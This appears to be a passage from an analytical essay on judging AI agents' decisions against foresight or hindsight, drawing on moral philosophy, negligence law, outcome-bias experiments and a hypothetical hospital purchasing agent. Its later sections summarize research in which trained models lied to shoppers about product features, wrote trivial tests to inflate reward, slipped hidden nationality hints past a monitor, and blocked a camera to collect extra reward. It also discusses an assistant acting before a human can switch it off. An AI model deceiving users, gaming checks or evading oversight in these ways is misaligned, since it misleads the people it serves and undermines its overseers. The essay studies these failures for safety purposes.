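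Norms are a substitute for knowing what particular designers want, and they don't always match it. An employer who had always hated the vase might have been happy to see it broken. But the worker had no way of knowing this, so walking around the vase was still right by the informed-designer test, which adds only the agent's information.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then vary the example. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, and an informed employer would want the worker to take the shortest path. But suppose the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. An employer who knew all this could reasonably want the worker either to take the shortest path or to protect the vase. A worker with a phone could call and ask, but the patients would have to wait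 for the answer. The call would be a small version of the renegotiation that some drafters plan for.

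## What does moral philosophy say about whose information matters?

Suppose a worker without a phone can't find out in time whether the vase is sacred. He takes the shortest path, breaks the vase, and learns afterwards that the patients revered it. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether someone in his position did what he ought to have done, mostly by asking what "ought" depends on.

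Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, begins with a doctor whose patient will soon die without treatment. All her evidence indicates that one treatment will cure him and the other will kill him, but the truth is the reverse. Which should she give? Philosophers have defended three answers:

- *The objective ought* depends on all the facts, including facts that nobody knows. The doctor ought to give the treatment that will actually cure the patient. G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson held this view.
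- *The evidence-relative ought* depends on the evidence available to the doctor, so she ought to give the treatment it supports. Michael Zimmerman, T. M. Scanlon and Kiesewetter are among its defenders. Errol Lord's version uses the facts that a person is in a position to know.
- *The belief-relative ought* depends on what the doctor actually believes. H. A. Prichard, W. D. Ross and Frank Jackson held versions of it.

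The evidence-relative and belief-relative views are both forms of perspectivism. They agree about this doctor because she believes what her evidence supports, but they differ when someone ignores the evidence. Kiesewetter objects that, on the belief-relative view, a person could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. A purchasing agent that read the alarm but kept believing that drug A was probably safe would then be right to buy A.

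The objective ought roughly matches the hindsight standard, and the evidence-relative ought roughly matches the action-time standard. Nothing on the list matches the specification-time standard, because the doctor decides for herself and nobody set her goal in advance.

### A choice that nobody thinks is best

In 1991 Jackson published a case that challenges the objective view. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for her patient John's minor skin complaint. One is mild and will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. The other two are strong. One would cure John completely and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

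Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8 and John's death is worth −10,000. X has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,995, and so does Y. Jill should obviously give the mild drug. But she knows it isn't the best drug for John, because either X or Y would cure him.

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a similar case that they take from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. A flood is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and the lowest miner drowns. With the miners equally likely to be in either shaft, the options are:

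| | Miners in the east shaft | Miners in the west shaft | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the east shaft | All ten live | All ten drown | 5 |
| Block the west shaft | All ten drown | All ten live | 5 |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live | 9 |

The rescuers should leave both shafts open unless they are more than 90% sure where the miners are. Yet they know this isn't the best option, since blocking the correct shaft would save everyone. Leaving both open is nearly as good wherever the miners are, while blocking the wrong shaft would be disastrous. If the rescuers followed a rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be best, they would block a shaft at random.

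An objectivist has to hold that the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Moore's defence was that people may be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably the best choice, even when it turns out not to be. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this can't justify the rescuers in saying they ought to leave both shafts open, because they know that isn't the best choice. The defence also fails for a driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road. Since a car is very unlikely to be coming, speeding through is almost certainly the best choice given all the facts, but the driver still shouldn't do it. The same odds might be acceptable if the only hazard were a mud puddle, because what the driver should do depends on how bad the possible harm is as well as how likely it is.

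Other objectivists separate what Jill ought to do from what she would deserve blame for. They agree that she would be to blame for giving X even if it happened to cure John, but still hold that she ought to give whichever drug is the cure. Kiesewetter replies that this gives Jill no guidance, or dangerous guidance. If rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to, a doctor who accepts objectivism must intend *not* to give the mild drug, and would have to run a 50% risk of killing John to cure a skin complaint. Thomson later moved to a weaker view, on which only facts that some human being could know count. Kiesewetter points out that the same problem arises if Jill knows that someone can tell X from Y.

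The hindsight standard has the same problem. In the hospital example, most purchases that were right on the evidence also turned out well, but at the mine the right choice is always wrong in hindsight. Rescuers who pick a shaft at random would be judged right half the time and lose ten miners the other half. Designers who rewarded an agent for being right in hindsight, without considering how wrong it was when it erred, would train it to gamble.

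### A rule the rescuers can't follow

Kolodny and MacFarlane use the miners to raise a puzzle about logic. If the miners are in the east shaft, the rescuers ought to block the east shaft. If the miners are in the west shaft, the rescuers ought to block the west shaft. The miners are in one or the other. It seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, but that conclusion is false.

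Kolodny and MacFarlane blame *modus ponens*, the rule that lets people infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. In their account, the word "if" temporarily adds P to what the rescuers know. If P is "the miners are in the east shaft," then blocking that shaft is best given the added information. But the miners can be there without the rescuers knowing it, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. The inference remains safe when people know P, or when the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's information, such as "they have a jackhammer" in "if the miners are in the east shaft, they have a jackhammer."

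Giving up unrestricted *modus ponens* is a drastic step, but we can learn something about policies from the example without taking it. The rescuers can't follow the policy "Block the shaft with the miners in it" because they can't observe where the miners are. "Buy A if it is safe, and otherwise buy B" has the same flaw. It describes what the hospital hopes for, and a reviewer who later faults the agent for breaking it is applying a rule that nobody could have followed.

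### The better-informed adviser

Suppose Jill has concluded that she ought to give the mild drug. Then a colleague who knows that X is the cure tells her, "No, you ought to give X." The colleague's advice is good, but Jill's conclusion was also right given her evidence, and the two statements seem to contradict each other.

Perhaps Jill and her colleague mean different things by "ought". Jill might mean what her evidence supports, while her colleague means what the facts support, or what the colleague's own evidence supports. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the two would then be talking past each other, like someone in Miami who says it is warm here and someone in Anchorage who replies that it isn't. But Jill and her colleague seem to disagree, since the colleague said "no" and Jill would probably answer "you're right" rather than "we're both right".

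Two meanings wouldn't be enough anyway. An adviser at the mine might not know where the miners are but understand the water better than the rescuers do. She knows that if they leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal the east shaft, and the west shaft will flood. If they block the west shaft, all the water will go east. If they block the east shaft, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide evenly. She tells them to block the east shaft because that is the only way to be sure of saving nine.

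She must mean that this is best on her own evidence, which is better than the rescuers' but still incomplete. She can't mean that it is best on their evidence, or that it is best given all the facts, because either blocking the west shaft or leaving both open would save all ten. An AI agent is usually in her position. Giving every such adviser a separate sense of "ought" leads to what Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

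Kiesewetter thinks perspectivists can keep a single meaning of "ought" if they pay attention to time. On his view, what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts, and by then her colleague will have told her about X. So the colleague's statement is true, and Jill's earlier conclusion was reasonable but mistaken. Zimmerman uses the evidence a person currently has, which seems to make the colleague's statement false when she makes it.

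Kiesewetter holds that if the colleague is out of earshot, Jill ought to give the mild drug, and that the colleague should agree on reflection. Jill also ought to give the mild drug if she hears the advice but has good reason to distrust it. If she distrusts it for no good reason, she ought to give X, because the evidence was available to her and she failed to use it.

He also adjusts the view for people who don't look for evidence. Suppose Jill has good reason to spend the night searching medical journals, and would learn from them that X is the cure. Then it is true that evening that she ought to give X the next day, because what she ought to do depends on the evidence she would have if she searched as she should. If she goes to bed and wakes too late to search, she ought to give the mild drug. Similarly, a purchasing agent that leaves the safety report unopened until it is too late may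 be right to buy A on the evidence it has, but it was wrong not to open the report. This duty to look has limits. If a former colleague had discovered the answer days earlier and Jill had no reason to call her, that discovery doesn't affect what Jill ought to do.

An awkward consequence is that the colleague's advice doesn't replace a false answer with a true one, because if the colleague says nothing, it is true that Jill ought to give the mild drug. Kiesewetter responds that people deciding what to do also care about getting good results, and better information helps with that. Similarly, he says, people want their beliefs to be true, but someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed shouldn't believe that it landed heads, even if it did.

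Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer a relativist answer, on which the truth of an "ought" statement depends on the information relevant to whoever is assessing it. On this view, Jill had good grounds for saying that she ought to give the mild drug, the colleague has good grounds for rejecting what she said, and Jill should take it back once she knows what the colleague knows. The two therefore genuinely disagree. Kiesewetter objects that relativism allows several incompatible truths about what Jill ought to do at a given time.

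### When the one who acts knows more

A person judging an AI agent may be in the opposite position to Jill's colleague. Suppose a rescuer at the mine hears tapping that makes it 95% likely that the miners are in the east shaft. His supervisor, who can't hear it over the radio, says, "You ought to leave both shafts open." Blocking the east shaft would now save 9.5 miners on average, compared with 9 if both stay open. The supervisor's remark was sensible given what she knew, but the rescuer has already taken her reasons into account and has also heard the tapping.

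The hospital's managers are in a similar position when the agent buys B after a false alarm. What ought the agent to have bought in March? The answer depends on the view, and in one case also on when the person judging does so:

| View | Judged in January, before the report | Judged in March, after reading the alarm | Judged in June, after A proves safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | A | A | A |
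| Kiesewetter's perspectivism | B | B | B |
| Relativism, using the judge's own information | A | B | A |

For an objectivist, the answer was A all along, though nobody in March had good reason to think so. For Kiesewetter, it was always B, because a statement in January about what the agent ought to do in March concerns the evidence it will have in March. On this view, designers who said "A" were wrong, though not at fault. They would have done better to say that they didn't know yet, as Jill should if she knows that other people in the room can tell X from Y.

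The relativist verdict changes twice, and by June it agrees with the hindsight standard. In later work, MacFarlane allows for a different verdict, because the relevant information needn't be the judge's own. When the issue is whether somebody acted reasonably, it can be the information that person had. On this view, a manager who asks in June whether the agent chose reasonably should answer "B".

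None of these views makes the designers' January beliefs a lasting standard for a purchase in March. Even a relativist who said "A" in January has to withdraw it after reading the alarm. But the philosophers' cases are simpler than the hospital's in some respects. Jill and her colleague both want John to recover and would agree on the odds if they had the same evidence, so nobody has to choose between their priors. Jill is also free to decide for herself, whereas the rescuer may need his supervisor's permission.

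The agent can also be right to place an order that the managers are right to stop, because the managers have to decide on their own evidence. Just as Jill ought to reject correct advice that she has good reason to distrust, they may have good reason to block a correct purchase. With the hospital's figures, though, they would have to be very distrustful. Suppose the agent tells them that there was an alarm, and they think that if this is false, the report was clear. B is still the better purchase on their evidence if they think the agent's claim is more than about 16% likely to be true.

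### Rightness and blame

Suppose the rescuer who heard tapping blocks the east shaft, but the miners are in the west one, and all ten drown. Blocking the west shaft would have been best, but he made the right choice on his evidence and doesn't deserve blame.

Schroeder (2022), in *Rationality in Retrospect*, distinguishes the correct choice, which depends on the facts, from the rational one, which depends on the chooser's information. In his example, Amy may keep the contents of one of three envelopes. She knows that the first holds $1,000, one of the other two holds $1,500, and the remaining one is empty. If the other two are equally likely to hold the $1,500, each is worth $750 on average, so she should take the $1,000. If she gambles, Schroeder would blame her for the choice whatever the result, though he would congratulate her if she won the $1,500 and commiserate if she got nothing.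 If the first envelope had held only $200, gambling would have been rational, and she would deserve no blame even if she got nothing.

Schroeder argues that people should ask what is correct when they choose and what was rational when they look back. This reverses the natural view, on which a poker player decides using the cards he can see and says "I should have folded" when he sees his opponent's. Schroeder's claim about choosing is hard to reconcile with Amy's case, since she knows that taking the $1,000 is incorrect and should take it anyway. The claim about looking back is more convincing, and it suits anyone reviewing an agent's past actions. It also resembles the law's approach to negligence, although experiments on hindsight suggest that people find it hard to apply.

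Schroeder ties blame closely to irrational choice, but a choice can be irrational without being blameworthy. The rescuer should block the east shaft only if he can be more than 90% sure that the miners are there. Blocking it is right if the tapping supports a figure of 91% and wrong if it supports 89%, but hardly anyone could hear the difference. Timothy Williamson has argued that people can't always know which side of such a line they are on, even when the line concerns only their own state of mind. Schroeder accepts this and still thinks that irrational choices deserve blame, which seems harsh on a rescuer who blocks the shaft at 89%.

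Someone can also make the right choice for a bad reason. The hospital's cost-minimizing agent does so whenever it buys B after an alarm. If A is in fact unsafe, B is the best purchase as well as the right one on the evidence. Blaming software may make no sense, but the hospital still has good reason to replace the agent.

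## Should the outcome count?

The hospital's managers won't replace its cost-minimizing agent until something makes them suspicious, often a bad result. How much should a bad result count against an agent?

According to Großmann, the outcome alone can't show whether an agent is misaligned. An aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the system, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

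Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence that someone expected, or an outcome that a user would have endorsed. If people don't settle the intention independently of the outcome, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and "misaligned" then just means that something went badly. If the agent buys drug B after an alarm and three patients get a rash, the managers can truthfully say that they never intended the rash, but they could say the same about every side effect of every drug.

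The other problem is that consequences have no end date. Großmann gives the example of a system that invents the Transformer in 2000. A reviewer in 2010 might see no harm, one in 2040 might see severe harm, and one in 2090 might think the benefits had outweighed it. If only consequences count, the verdict would change twice, although the system finished its work in 2000.

In another of his examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimize a protein interaction for a treatment. On current knowledge, this may be harmless. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same capability could now help someone do harm. The pathogen might already have existed unnoticed in the wild when the work began. On a cautious view of alignment, the system should perhaps stop helping with the task, because of a fact nobody knew at the start.

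### Fixing the intention and fixing the information

Großmann concludes that people should assess alignment against intentions or other targets they fixed in advance. This doesn't settle which information to use. The hospital fixed its intention in January, when it wrote down the values 10, −40 and 4. Judged against that intention, buying B after a false alarm is wrong given January's information, right given March's and wrong given June's.

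His argument also supports fixing the information in January if "intention" means a consequence that the designers expected, such as the purchase of A, because fixing that intention also fixes their January beliefs. It doesn't if "intention" means the broader goal of serving patients, which doesn't include those beliefs. The broader goal is the better reading for an agent that has to respond to news, because the hospital wanted A only as a means to that goal.

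He worries that reviewers will change the standard after they see the harm. They can prevent this by keeping a record of what the agent had read when it acted, since nothing that happens later can add to that record. The alarm was already in the record when the agent placed the order. His argument is therefore a good reason to exclude what people learned after the action, but not what the agent learned between January and March.

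In the pathogen example, if nobody had discovered the pathogen when the system did the work, the system did nothing wrong. If a warning came out after the company gave its instructions but before the system started, a system that had read the warning should have stopped or asked, even though the company's intention is the same in both cases.

Großmann's objection is a bigger problem for the informed-designer test, because the test depends on what designers would have endorsed, and people will usually try to judge this after something has gone wrong. Managers who know that A was safe may sincerely believe they would have ignored the alarm. The test works only if people can set aside what they have learned since.

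### The negligence rule

Großmann compares his position to negligence law, which he describes as judging an action by what was knowable at the time. He cites *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), which explains the American version. Someone suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. The damage is necessary for a claim, but it doesn't prove the breach. To decide whether there was a breach, a court has to consider what the defendant should have known when deciding what to do.

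Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for the breach in a 1947 opinion. Let *P* be the probability of an injury, *L* the size of the loss, and *B* the burden of preventing it. A defendant who took no precaution may be liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. If a precaution costs $100,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 10%.

This is close to the action-time standard, except that people are also responsible for what they should have found out. The relevant time is when the defendant acted or failed to act. If a city decided in May not to staff a bridge over the winter and then received a flood warning in January, a jury would judge its response to the warning by what it should have known in January. The legal comparison therefore supports counting the safety report that the hospital's agent received in March.

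### Can people ignore what happened next?

Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment shows how hard the rule is to apply. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates one of three versions of a half-hour audio recording with slides. In the first, a city committee was deciding whether to pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge during the winter, in case ice or debris caught under it and caused a flood. In the second, the city had decided not to hire one, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the owner was suing. Six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so participants had to decide whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

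The third version was the same trial with extra instructions. The judge warned about hindsight and asked participants to think of other ways in which events might have turned out. The results were:

| Version | Would hire the operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| After the flood, with the warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

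Both trial versions told participants to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but most participants still condemned a choice that three-quarters of the first group had made.

The study was small, and participants decided alone, unlike a jury. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame than a planning meeting does. People who reached the same decision gave similar probabilities whether or not they knew about the flood, so some may have settled on a verdict first and then picked a probability on the matching side of 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the first group might have been the one in error, if people underestimate the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. Even so, a city that made a reasonable decision in advance would have had a poor chance in court.

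Some of the higher estimates could have been reasonable estimates of the risk. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 4% or 14%. The average is 9%, so the operator isn't worth hiring. A flood in the first winter makes the higher figure more likely and raises the average to nearly 12%. The city should now hire an operator for next winter, but that doesn't make last winter's decision negligent.

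*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors that can affect such verdicts. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. Correcting hindsight bias wouldn't necessarily correct outcome bias, because people who know exactly what the odds were might still judge a decision by its result.

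Baron and Hershey tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) by telling participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated the quality of thinking behind 15 medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases with the same decision but different outcomes, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average.

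The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect their ratings. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias.

A later experiment used gambles, where participants could hardly suspect that the decision maker knew something they didn't. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome influenced them even when he turned it down. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

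Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Both differences are large, at 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists this as the only recorded replication and classes it as successful.

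Unlike the students in 1988, most of the online participants thought outcomes should count. Only 44 clearly said they shouldn't, and these participants still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, though the size of the effect is quite uncertain in such a small group.

So asking reviewers to disregard the outcome probably won't work, and it would be safer not to tell them what it was. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn the result, but they see enormous practical difficulties, since jurors can guess that something went wrong. A hospital could hide the outcome more easily by mixing the order under review with ordinary ones and giving a pharmacist only what the agent had read.

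### When an outcome fills a gap

Baron and Hershey think people should sometimes consider the outcome when judging a decision. When a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, the outcome can be a clue to it. They consider it reasonable to start by suspecting a bad decision if all anyone knows is that it ended in disaster.

The hospital's managers were in a similar position when they had seen the invoice for B but not the safety report, and put the probability of a wrong goal at about 0.30. If they then learn that A was unsafe, it becomes more likely that there was an alarm and that a sound agent would have bought B, so the probability of a wrong goal drops to about 0.06. If they learn that A was safe, the probability rises to about 0.51. Once they have read the alarm, learning whether A was safe makes no difference, as before.

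Baron and Hershey also say that an outcome reveals nothing about what the decision maker values. That is right when the judge has all the decision maker's evidence, as in their experiments. But it is too strong for the managers, who can use the outcome to guess what was in the report, then use that guess to work out what the purchase shows about the agent's goal.

### Training on consequences

People can also learn from outcomes what to do next time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes to fix a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so if the answer is advice, they have to guess how well it will work out. The model can then get a better rating by making them too optimistic.

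Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

- The *foresight value* is E[EU(*s*, *z*; *θ*)], averaged over the person's beliefs about *s*.
- The *hindsight value* is E[EU(*s*, *z*; *θ*)], averaged over a world model's beliefs about *s*.

Here *s* is the state of the world, *z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation, *θ* is their preferences, and EU is the expected utility of what they go on to do and experience. A world model simulates what happens next. The two values differ only in whether they use the person's probabilities or the world model's. The person's probabilities depend on what the chatbot told them, but designers can keep the world model's probabilities independent of what it said, for instance by leaving the conversation out of the model's prompt.

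In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, a world model simulates the result, and an evaluator rates the advice after seeing that result. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make the simulated result look better by exaggerating.

Their theoretical result concerns how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If the evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

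γᴺ⁺¹ × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ)

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step, and γ again gives later rewards less weight. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, so that the highest possible total is 10. With *N* = 0 the error could be as large as 9. With *N* = 20 it is at most about 1.1, and with *N* = 50 about 0.05. Their theorem applies the same bound to an evaluator who compares two results and is more likely to choose the better one the further apart they are. The bound covers the error from stopping early, but not errors in the simulation.

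The main experiments used a shopping chatbot that could see every product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. Another language model played the shopper, the evaluator and the world model.

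A version of the model Llama-2-7b trained on immediate ratings achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' average score was −0.71. For example, it learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When it was trained with simulated hindsight instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and the score was 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the hindsight.

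Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8b with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. They could tell the difference only after they learned whether the product met their needs.

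It is easy to simulate whether a television has the right resolution, but Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer, more complicated chains of events. A world model that left out a drug's effect on the heart would simulate healthy patients, and an agent trained on those results would keep buying the drug.

### Training on foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite. They are concerned with agents that act over several steps and may use an early step to corrupt a later measurement. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it trains each action to maximize its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each action to maximize only

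*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may look as far ahead as they like, but mustn't wait to see what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when a MONA agent chooses an action, its objective gives it no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It does still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now. They compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

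- *Writing code.* A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA version had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
- *Reviewing loans.* A model summarized each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by making the summary more or less favourable, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA it didn't.
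- *Pushing boxes.* An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and got rewards for both. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried basing the approval on results. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on how good that decision was. The summaries began to include hints about nationality again. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to.

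A drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. MONA's developers give the example of the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move. In January 2025, the developers wrote that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

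### Why the two results are compatible

Liang and colleagues found that feedback on outcomes makes a chatbot more honest, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it makes cheating return. The results differ because the two systems could influence different things. The shopping chatbot could change what shoppers expected but not which features a television had, so the outcome was the more reliable signal. The code-writing model wrote the tests and could therefore influence the outcome measure, so the overseer's judgement was more reliable.

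Farquhar and colleagues briefly discuss RLHS, which they regard as a remedy for flattery. Flattery takes only one step, and MONA can't prevent it. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they expect that using foresight and dealing with flattery by other means will be safer.

A hospital could apply the same distinction. If nurses record how patients fare, the purchasing agent can't easily alter the records, so it makes sense to train the agent on them. If the agent also decides which patients get follow-up tests, it could make its results look better by ordering fewer tests, so the hospital should rely more on a pharmacist's opinion of each decision.

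### How many cases does it take?

Outcomes can be a good basis for training because training can average over many cases, even though a single outcome is weak evidence that the goal was wrong. RLHS used 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Baron and Hershey likewise say that people can update their probabilities from outcomes only over a series of similar decisions.

Suppose the hospital's agent orders many different drugs, each with the same odds and values as A. If it buys the new drug after an alarm, there is a 36% chance that the drug is safe, which would make ignoring the alarm look like the right choice. After three such purchases, ignoring alarms still looks better than buying the older drug only if all three drugs were safe, and the chance of that is about 5%. So the agent usually learns to heed alarms after a few cases.

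It can take far more evidence to show that an agent has the wrong goal. The sound agent's purchase is wrong in hindsight in 6.5% of orders, while an agent that secretly favours the makers of new drugs, and so always buys the new one, is wrong in hindsight in 10%. If the managers start with a probability of 0.05 that their agent is the biased one, a single bad result raises it only to about 0.075. An agent that always buys the older, cheaper drug is much easier to catch, because it is wrong in hindsight in 90% of orders.

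The table gives roughly how many orders the managers would need, on average, to raise the probability of a wrong goal from 0.05 to at least 0.95 when the agent really has it:

| What the managers see | Agent that always buys the older drug | Agent that always buys the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether each purchase was best in hindsight | 3 | 670 |
| Only which drug the agent bought | 3 | 45 |
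| Each purchase and its safety report | 1 | 8 |

The figure in the last row is so low because a sound agent never buys the new drug after an alarm, and an alarm occurs in about one in eight orders. The managers would learn about as much from reading eight reports as from finding out how 670 purchases turned out.

These figures hold only if the agent is either sound or has one particular wrong goal. An agent that had the right goal but was certain that every new drug is safe would also buy the new drug every time. It would have the same record as the agent that favours the makers, however many orders the managers checked. To tell the two apart, the managers would have to find out what the agent believed.

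## How can people judge an agent that knows more than they do?

An agent's beliefs are hard to check when they come from documents that nobody else has read. If an agent can excuse an unexpected purchase by citing private information, a misaligned agent can give the same excuse as a well-aligned one.

Bayes' rule shows how serious the problem is. It multiplies the odds that the agent has a wrong goal by how many times more often a misaligned agent would do what the managers saw. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.05 that the goal is wrong, see an invoice for drug B, and can't get hold of the safety report. Their conclusion depends on two rates, which the table assumes:

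| How often a sound agent buys B | How often a misaligned agent buys B | Probability of a wrong goal after an invoice for B |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 12.5% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.12 |

The top row shows the cost-minimizing agent from earlier. In the third row, the misaligned agent buys B for bad reasons but no more often than a sound agent would, so the invoice is no evidence of misalignment. In the bottom row, the agent has access to much more than one report, and a sound agent would find good reason to buy B in 40% of orders. This makes an unexpected purchase weaker evidence of a wrong goal, so agents with more private information are harder to judge by their actions.

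Asking the agent to explain itself may not help. A sound agent that bought B will say there was an alarm, but a misaligned one might say so too. If both would always give this explanation, hearing it doesn't change the probability that the agent is sound. The explanation helps if managers can check it, for instance by looking up the report.

### An off switch with private information

People can avoid relying on explanations by having the agent wait for permission. Hadfield-Menell and other researchers studied this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human who may switch it off. If the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, an assistant that shares her goals has no reason to avoid the switch, because she will use it only when stopping is better.

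Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant does. Their version goes as follows:

1. Chance picks the state of the world, and the human and the assistant each observe part of it.
2. The assistant acts at once, switches itself off, or waits.
3. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.
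4. Both receive the same payoff.

Because the payoff is shared, the assistant has the right goal by assumption.

In their main example, a woman wants the assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained either legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

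| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average over both versions is 1.

The human and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits for her approval only when it has modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant waits, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, the highest they can get. So in the best plan the assistant sometimes acts before she can stop it, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing. This includes running legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have been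 right to stop.

Communication could remove the problem by letting the assistant tell her which code it had. It could then always wait, and she would run only compatible code, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an assistant can report everything it has observed, always waiting is one of the best plans. The same is true if the human already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

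Garber and colleagues show that giving either side more information never lowers the shared payoff, as long as both then follow the best plan. Between these extremes, though, more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. When the assistant waits, she can infer that it has the other type, and she knows enough about her computer to use that information.

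Limited communication can have the same effect. In some games, adding one message to the set the assistant can choose from changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If a hospital lets its agent send short notes, the agent won't necessarily ask permission more often.

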